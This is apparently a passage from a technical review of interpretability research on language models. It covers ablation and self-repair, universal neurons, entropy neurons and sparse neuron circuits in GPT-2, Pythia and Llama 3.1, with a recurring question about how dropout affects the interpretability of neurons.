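Gupta and colleagues suggest that suppression develops to correct an overshoot. In the four smaller Pythia models, the correct name's lead over the other name rose above its final value partway through the network and then fell. Suppression and overshoot also broadly developed together during training. But the explanation is tentative, because the average overshoot disappeared when the team compared the correct name with the whole vocabulary instead of the other name.

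Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu (2026), in *Every Ablation Is a Dose*, argue that components which seem to switch on after an ablation were already responding to the removed signal. Instead of deleting the signal, they varied its strength λ. At λ = 1, it has its normal value. At λ = −1, it has its value on a matching prompt with the opposite answer, and λ = 0 is halfway between. The contribution of a later component r was close to a straight line:

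E_r(λ) = own_r + γ_r λ

They call a component with a negative γ_r a *counterweight*. If own_r is 1.1 and γ_r is −0.5, the component contributes 0.6 normally, 1.1 when the signal is neutral and 1.6 when it is reversed. The component has no threshold at which it switches on.

Ahmad and colleagues tested 81 components of Llama 3, Gemma 2, Qwen2.5 and Mistral models on true-or-false questions. They found a reliable slope in 68 components, and 52 of those were counterweights. On the name task in GPT-2, seven of the ten heads they could test followed the line, and all seven were counterweights. This agrees with Gong and colleagues' finding that the backup heads contributed 0.57 before any ablation.

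The relationship was linear only for λ between −1 and 1, and the 81 components were already linked to words for truth or falsehood, so other components may behave differently. The theory also doesn't explain why counterweights develop, so dropout could still affect their number or strength.

In the same study, rescaling explained at most 4.5% of the response, much less than the 30% Rushing and Nanda reported. The difference may come from the intervention, because deleting a head often reduces the norm of the residual stream, while replacing a signal with its opposite doesn't necessarily do so.

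### Ranking heads and neurons by ablation

Ranking components by how much performance drops when each is removed can underrate both the name movers and the backup heads. Other heads compensate for a missing name mover, and removing a backup head has little effect while the name movers are still working.

Gong and colleagues measured how badly this affects the search for backup heads. Their score is the chance that a method ranks a random backup head above a random head of any other kind, so guessing gives 50%. Ranking heads by ablating them one at a time scored 60%. Their own method scored 94%. It removes the name movers first, then ranks the remaining heads by how much their ablation effects have grown. A head whose effect rises from 0.05 to 0.6 ranks high, while one whose effect stays at 0.6 gets a ranking score of zero.

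The method depends on removing the right heads first. It scored only about 40% when the team removed other sets of three heads, causing similar damage. Across several kinds of head, including some outside the name task, its rankings only weakly matched how much repair each head did.

Ordinary ablation is often enough to find the main parts of a circuit. A few components matter far more than the rest, so partial repair seldom changes which ones stand out, as Rushing and Nanda point out. Ablation is less reliable for borderline components. Reporting a component's direct effect alongside its total effect would show where repair might have changed the ranking.

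Comparing ablation scores between models is riskier. In the Pythia table, removing about 0.8 logits of direct contribution raised the 1B model's score by 0.23 but lowered the 12B model's score by 0.58. From ablation alone, the heads would seem slightly harmful in the 1B model and important in the 12B model, although neither model had dropout. So if removing a head does less damage in GPT-2 than in Llama, we can't conclude that dropout is the reason.

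The replacement value also affects the ranking. Suppose a neuron's activation is 3 on a true statement and 1 on the matching false one. Setting it to 2 removes the difference. Setting it to 0 on the true statement reverses the signal, because 0 is below the false statement's value. Setting it to 0 corresponds to λ = −2 on Ahmad and colleagues' scale. With resample ablation, λ depends on the prompt that supplies the replacement.

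Rushing and Nanda suggest either holding the normalisation fixed or avoiding zero ablation. When Gong and colleagues held the normalisation fixed, their score for finding backup heads rose from 94% to 98%, so rescaling had partly obscured them.

Neurons that take part in erasure are especially easy to misjudge. On ordinary text, such a neuron lowers the logit of the correct answer, so removing it may improve the prediction and make it look harmful. Its activation also depends on what earlier layers have predicted. *The Hydra Effect* warns that erasure layers may have no clear meaning in terms of the input. If the same is true of their neurons, the passages that activate one may share no obvious topic, even if the neuron always has the same function.

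## Interpretable neurons in GPT-2, Pythia and Llama

Self-repair makes it harder to measure how much a neuron matters, but the neuron may still respond to something recognisable. Pythia and Llama 3.1 were trained without dropout, yet Pythia has such neurons, and about 200 neurons in Llama 3.1 are enough to reproduce a simple grammatical behaviour. This suggests that dropout isn't what makes neurons interpretable. It's less clear whether dropout changes how many interpretable neurons a model has, because GPT-2, Pythia and Llama also differ in many other ways.

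### Neurons that recur across training runs

If the same model is trained several times from different random starting weights, some neurons may appear in every run. Gurnee, Horsley and colleagues (2024), in *Universal Neurons in GPT2 Language Models*, called these *universal neurons*. They expected such neurons to be easier to interpret, because a neuron that recurs is less likely to be an accident of one run. They studied five replicas of GPT-2 small and five of GPT-2 medium, all trained by other researchers, and repeated the analysis on Pythia-160M.

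The replicas are useful here because their dropout rate is known, unlike that of OpenAI's original. Gurnee and colleagues list a rate of 0.1 for both replica sizes and 0 for Pythia-160M. They note that dropout in the replicas acted on the output of each MLP layer, not on the neurons.

The team ran 100 million tokens of text through the models. For each neuron in one replica, they found the neuron in each of the other four whose activations had the highest correlation with it. A high correlation could just mean that the two models contain similar information, without either having a neuron dedicated to it. To allow for this, the team also looked for the best match after multiplying each layer's activations by a random matrix, which is roughly a rotation. They then calculated the *excess correlation*:

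ϱᵢ = average over the other models of (maxⱼ ρᵢⱼ − maxⱼ ρ̄ᵢⱼ)

Here ρᵢⱼ is the correlation between neuron i and neuron j of the other model, and ρ̄ᵢⱼ is the correlation between neuron i and the jth random mixture of neurons. Suppose a neuron's best matches have an average correlation of 0.8. If the best mixtures average 0.2, the excess is 0.6. If they average 0.5, the excess is only 0.3, because random mixtures also match the neuron fairly well.

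Gurnee and colleagues counted a neuron as universal if its excess correlation was above 0.5:

| Model | Dropout rate | Neurons | Universal neurons |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 small (replica) | 0.1 | 36,864 | 4.16% |
| GPT-2 medium (replica) | 0.1 | 98,304 | 1.23% |
| Pythia-160M | 0 | 36,864 | 1.26% |

The paper's count of 1,253 neurons in GPT-2 medium is 1.27% of the total, but the difference is too small to matter. The team acknowledges that the threshold of 0.5 is arbitrary. Still, a neuron with a good match in one replica usually had a good match in all of them. For universal neurons in GPT-2 medium, the correlations in the best-matching and worst-matching replicas differed by only about 0.1 on average.

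### Comparing the three rates

The shares of universal neurons in these models don't show an effect of dropout. They differ by almost three percentage points between GPT-2 small and GPT-2 medium, which have the same dropout rate, and are nearly identical in GPT-2 medium and Pythia-160M, which differ in dropout.

They don't rule one out either. Pythia-160M and GPT-2 small have the same width and the same number of layers and neurons. If we compared only those two, we'd find over three times as many universal neurons in the model with dropout.

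Gurnee and colleagues speculate that larger models have a smaller share of universal neurons. This could explain the low figure for GPT-2 medium but not the one for Pythia-160M, which is no larger than GPT-2 small. Dropout could explain Pythia's figure but not GPT-2 medium's. Both explanations could be right, but then the closeness of the two low figures would be a coincidence.

Other differences between the GPT-2 replicas and Pythia might also affect how often the same neuron develops in different runs. The GPT-2 replicas were trained on web pages, while Pythia was trained on the Pile, which also includes books, code and academic papers. The test text came from the Pile too, so it was closer to Pythia's training data. The models also represent word positions differently, and Pythia's attention and MLP layers run in parallel.

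### What universal neurons do

Most of the universal neurons that Gurnee and colleagues examined have clear interpretations. Some respond to one word or part of a word, and others to a grammatical feature such as negation or to a topic such as medicine. For 18 of the 26 letters, GPT-2 medium has a universal neuron that responds most to the letter on its own and less to tokens that begin with it.

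In all three models, universal neurons are usually inactive and occasionally very active, as we'd expect of a neuron that detects one uncommon thing. In other neurons, the inputs to the activation function are closer to a normal distribution, as they would be if each neuron combined many unrelated signals. Pythia-160M, which was trained without dropout, shows the same contrast as the GPT-2 replicas, so the contrast doesn't depend on dropout.

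The team also studied how neurons affect the output. *Prediction neurons* raise the logits of a related set of tokens, such as years, and *suppression neurons* lower them. In GPT-2 medium, prediction neurons become more common from about halfway through the model, and suppression neurons outnumber them at the very end. Five Pythia models (410 million to 6.9 billion parameters) show largely the same pattern. Late neurons therefore developed similar roles with and without dropout, though the roles may not be equally clear in both.

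Many universal neurons seemed to have near-duplicates in the same model. GPT-2 medium had 105 that responded to the marker at the start of the text. Gurnee and colleagues considered dropout as an explanation, but as we saw for GPT-2, masking a layer's output doesn't reward a model for spreading a feature over several neurons.

Comparing the neurons' weights revealed very few exact copies. Two neurons may respond to the same common feature but to different rare ones, or they may estimate the same thing slightly differently, so that their average is more accurate. Similar weights were more common in GPT-2 small than in GPT-2 medium or Pythia-160M, so the two GPT-2 models, both trained with dropout, differ here too.

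Nandan, Chou and colleagues (2025), in *Universal Neurons in GPT-2*, tested how much the small replicas depend on their universal neurons. They analysed five replicas at three points in training. The share of universal neurons rose from 4.74% a quarter of the way through to 5.71% at three-quarters, and over 80% of the universal neurons at one point remained universal at the next. These percentages aren't directly comparable with the earlier 4.16%, because the team used 5 million tokens instead of 100 million and compared the replicas in pairs instead of averaging over four.

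Zeroing all the universal neurons changed the model's predictions substantially, and zeroing those in the first layer did the most damage. This fits Gurnee and colleagues' finding that neurons for single words are mostly in the first two layers, where they seem to add detail to the token embeddings. Without them, every later layer receives poorer information about the words.

Nandan and colleagues also report that zeroing all the *non*-universal neurons had little effect. This is difficult to believe, because it would mean that GPT-2 small works almost as well without about 94% of its neurons. The team also calls these neurons a control, so they may have zeroed only a sample of them. Until this is clear, the safer conclusion is that universal neurons matter a lot as a group. There are about 2,000 of them, so losing any one might still have little effect on the model.

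### Neurons that adjust confidence

Some neurons have a clear function without responding to any particular subject. Among neurons with unusually large weights, Gurnee and colleagues found one in the last layer of GPT-2 medium that had almost no direct effect on the logits. Weight decay penalizes large weights during training, so the neuron was probably doing something useful. When they increased its activation, the model's next-token probabilities became more spread out, but the ranking of tokens stayed much the same. They called it an *entropy neuron*, after the standard measure of that spread.

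Stolfo, Wu and colleagues (2024), in *Confidence Regulation Neurons in Language Models*, worked out how these neurons lower the model's confidence:

1. The neuron adds a large vector to the residual stream, pointing in directions that the unembedding (the matrix that produces the logits) almost ignores.
2. This makes the stream longer, so the final layer normalisation divides everything in it by a larger number.
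3. The logits move closer together, and softmax turns them into more even probabilities.

Suppose two tokens have logits of 4 and 2, which give them probabilities of 88% and 12%. If an entropy neuron doubles the length of the stream, the logits become 2 and 1, and the probabilities become 73% and 27%. The first token is still more likely, but the model's loss is lower if the second is correct.

The mechanism depends on directions in the residual stream that have almost no effect on the logits after unembedding. GPT-2 small has about a dozen of these among its 768 directions, and Stolfo and colleagues call them an *effective null space*. The model's six main entropy neurons write almost entirely into this space.

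To measure how much of a neuron's effect works through normalisation, the team replaced its activation with the average and recorded the typical change in loss, then repeated this with the normalisation held fixed. If the loss changed by 0.010 in the first case and 0.002 in the second, normalisation would account for 80% of the effect. The measured share was about 80% for entropy neurons in GPT-2 small, LLaMA2-7B and Microsoft's Phi-2, and 30% to 40% for those in Pythia and Google's Gemma 2B. Holding the normalisation fixed made no significant difference for randomly chosen neurons in GPT-2 small.

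The strength of this mechanism doesn't consistently vary with the dropout rate. LLaMA2-7B was probably trained without dropout, as Pythia was, but its entropy neurons work through normalisation about as much as GPT-2's do. Stolfo and colleagues suspect that differences in architecture and training settings explain the variation between models.

A single entropy neuron can have a large effect. The team gave GPT-2 small a passage of 100 tokens followed by an exact copy, which the model can predict with great confidence. During the copy, they kept one entropy neuron's activation from rising above its average in the original passage. Entropy fell by up to 70%, so the neuron had been greatly limiting the model's confidence. On repeated phrases in ordinary text, entropy fell by up to 20%. The strongest entropy neuron in LLaMA2-7B has a similar effect. Without its extra activity, the model was more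 confident, and its loss was higher when its prediction was wrong but lower when it was right.

Stolfo and colleagues also identified *token frequency neurons*, which move the model's prediction towards or away from each token's overall frequency. GPT-2 small and Pythia-1B both have neurons that produce about 60% of their effect this way. As with entropy neurons, a model evidently doesn't need dropout to develop these neurons.

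### The same Pythia model with and without dropout

Stolfo and colleagues also compared two versions of Pythia-160M that were identical except that one had been trained with dropout on the residual stream. They compared the singular values of the two models' unembeddings rather than the neurons. These values measure how much the unembedding scales vectors along different directions in the stream. For example, a vector of length 1 along a direction with a singular value of 0.01 produces a logit vector of length 0.01.

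The unembedding's singular values were generally lower in the version trained with dropout, and the gap was widest for the ten or so smallest. Dropout therefore seems to have left more room for entropy neurons. The team infers that these neurons should be more common in models trained with dropout, but didn't count them in the two versions, so the evidence that dropout changes the neurons is only indirect.

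Stolfo and colleagues expected this result because they think dropout encourages a model to store information redundantly, which would leave some directions unused. But noise alone could have the same effect. Suppose the unembedding reads a direction whose signal has variance s, and dropout adds noise with variance n. To minimise squared error, the weight on that direction should be multiplied by

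s / (s + n)

With n = 0.1, a strong signal with s = 1 keeps 91% of its weight, while a weak one with s = 0.01 keeps only 9%. A model that was only learning to ignore noisy directions would therefore also have lower singular values, especially at the bottom of the range. This is only a rough guide, because a real unembedding is trained on next-token probabilities and not squared error, but it means that a larger null space isn't proof of redundancy.

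### Small circuits in Llama 3.1

Gurnee and colleagues took the scarcity of universal neurons as further evidence that single neurons are the wrong unit for studying most of what a network does. Many researchers had already turned instead to the features found by sparse autoencoders (SAEs). *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* (Arora, Wu and colleagues, 2026) argues that researchers gave up on neurons too soon.

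They mainly tested Llama 3.1 8B, using prompts such as "The secretaries near the cars", where the next word should be "have" and not "has". They looked for a *circuit*, a small set of neurons responsible for the choice, as follows:

1. Pair each prompt with one whose subject has the opposite number, such as "The secretary near the cars".
2. For each neuron, multiply the difference in its activation between the two prompts by the gradient, which estimates how much a small change in that activation affects the logit difference between the two verbs. If the activation is 3 on one prompt and 1 on the other, and the gradient is 0.2, the neuron scores 0.4.
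3. Average the scores over 300 pairs and keep the neurons with the highest.
4. On 40 new pairs, replace every other neuron's activation with its average and check whether the model still prefers the right verb.

The team scored each circuit C for *faithfulness*:

(m(C) − m(∅)) / (m(M) − m(∅))

m(C) is the average logit difference when only the circuit is left intact, m(M) is that of the full model, and m(∅) is what remains when every neuron has its average value. A score of 1 means that the circuit does as well as the full model. They also ran the test in reverse, removing the circuit and leaving the rest intact. A complete circuit should leave a score of 0.

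About 200 neurons came close to perfect scores on both tests. This is a tiny fraction of the total, because Llama 3.1 8B has about 459,000 neurons at each token position and the team counted a neuron separately at each position.

The result depended partly on how the gradient was calculated. The usual method, integrated gradients, averages the gradient over several steps between the two activations. With this method, circuits of neurons were somewhat larger than circuits of SAE features. A newer method, RelP, calculates the gradient only once, holding attention weights and other nonlinear parts of the model constant. With RelP, neurons did about as well as SAE features. Some of the apparent advantage of SAEs may therefore have come from choosing neurons with a poor method.

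The choice of activations also mattered. With integrated gradients, circuits made of neurons were about 100 times smaller than circuits made of coordinates of the MLP layers' outputs. Earlier work had often used those outputs to represent the "neuron" approach, which made it look worse than it was. Each MLP layer mixes its neurons together to produce its outputs and applies no activation function afterwards, so Arora and colleagues suggest that the difference comes from the neurons' privileged basis. But each layer also has fewer output coordinates than neurons (4,096 versus 14,336), so a random rotation of the neurons, like Gurnee and colleagues' baseline, would be a cleaner test because it keeps the number the same.

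Arora and colleagues found similar results in two sizes of Gemma 2. Llama 3.1 and Gemma 2 were probably both pretrained without dropout, so dropout probably isn't necessary for a behaviour to depend on a small set of neurons. Nobody ran the same test on versions of these models trained with dropout, so its effect on the size of these circuits is unknown.

A small circuit isn't necessarily easy to understand. In another experiment, the team asked the instruction-tuned Llama 3.1 for the capital of the state containing Dallas. They traced the answer to 257 neurons, picked out 23 with especially meaningful descriptions, and sorted those into groups, including "Texas" and "say a capital". Suppressing the "Texas" group made the model name the capitals of other states. On most of 50 similar questions, changing the activation of a single "say a capital" neuron made the model name the state instead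 of its capital.

These interventions are good evidence that the chosen neurons do what their descriptions suggest. But the other 234 neurons had less helpful descriptions, and the team acknowledges that a reasonably complete circuit is still too large for a person to interpret easily. Some neurons in the grammar circuits also respond to more than one thing. One responds to plural subjects in English and, less clearly, to Spanish and Portuguese forms of "to be able to".

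A difference in what they tested helps reconcile Arora and colleagues' result with Gurnee and colleagues' more pessimistic one. Gurnee and colleagues tested whether a neuron recurs in other training runs, while Arora and colleagues tested whether a few neurons in one model can account for a behaviour. A neuron can be important to a task even if it has several meanings or doesn't recur in other runs.

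### Why gated MLPs have special axes

GPT-2 and Pythia apply GELU to each neuron separately, which is enough to make their neuron axes special. Llama uses a *gated MLP*, which also multiplies two vectors together entry by entry:

a = SiLU(W_gate x) ⊙ (W_up x)

SiLU is another smooth variant of ReLU, and ⊙ is the entry-by-entry product. A neuron is one entry of the vector a, so its activation is a gate value multiplied by a second value. A third matrix then maps a back to the width of the residual stream.

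The multiplication would make the axes special even without SiLU. The entry-by-entry product of (1, 0) and (0, 1) is (0, 0), which stays (0, 0) under any rotation. Rotating both vectors by 45 degrees first gives about (0.71, 0.71) and (−0.71, 0.71), whose product is (−0.5, 0.5). The order of rotation and multiplication therefore changes the result, as the order of rotation and ReLU does. The multiplication has this effect at every step of training and when the model is in use, whereas dropout affects the axes only during training.

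Gating also changes what a neuron's activation can represent. GELU never goes below about −0.17, so a GPT-2 neuron can be strongly active only when its activation is positive. In a gated MLP, the second value can be large and negative, which can make the activation large and negative too. A Llama neuron can therefore represent different things depending on its sign. The neuron that responds to plural subjects in English has a negative activation for those subjects and a positive one for the Spanish and Portuguese verb forms. Arora and colleagues therefore give each neuron two descriptions, one for each sign. Averaging the two signs, or looking only at the highest activations, would miss part of what such a neuron does.

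Arora and colleagues suggest that gated MLPs may let a model fit in more features while still using few neurons for each task, but they didn't test this against an ungated model.

If they are right, comparing GPT-2 with Llama could be misleading about the effect of dropout. Gating and pretraining without dropout became common during the same years, and Shazeer's 2020 experiments with T5 used both. If removing dropout made neurons harder to interpret and gating made them easier to interpret, the two effects could cancel out. Llama's neurons would then look as meaningful as GPT-2's even though dropout mattered.

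To separate the two, researchers would need to compare models with the same MLP design that differ only in dropout. None of these four teams compared what single neurons respond to in such models, though Stolfo and colleagues came closest, with their two versions of Pythia-160M. Counting universal neurons would require more than one pair of models, since the measure requires finding the same neuron in several runs. Five runs of Pythia-160M with dropout and five without, all trained on the same text, would be enough to repeat Gurnee and colleagues' analysis. A second set of runs with dropout applied to the neurons themselves would test the kind of dropout used in T5.
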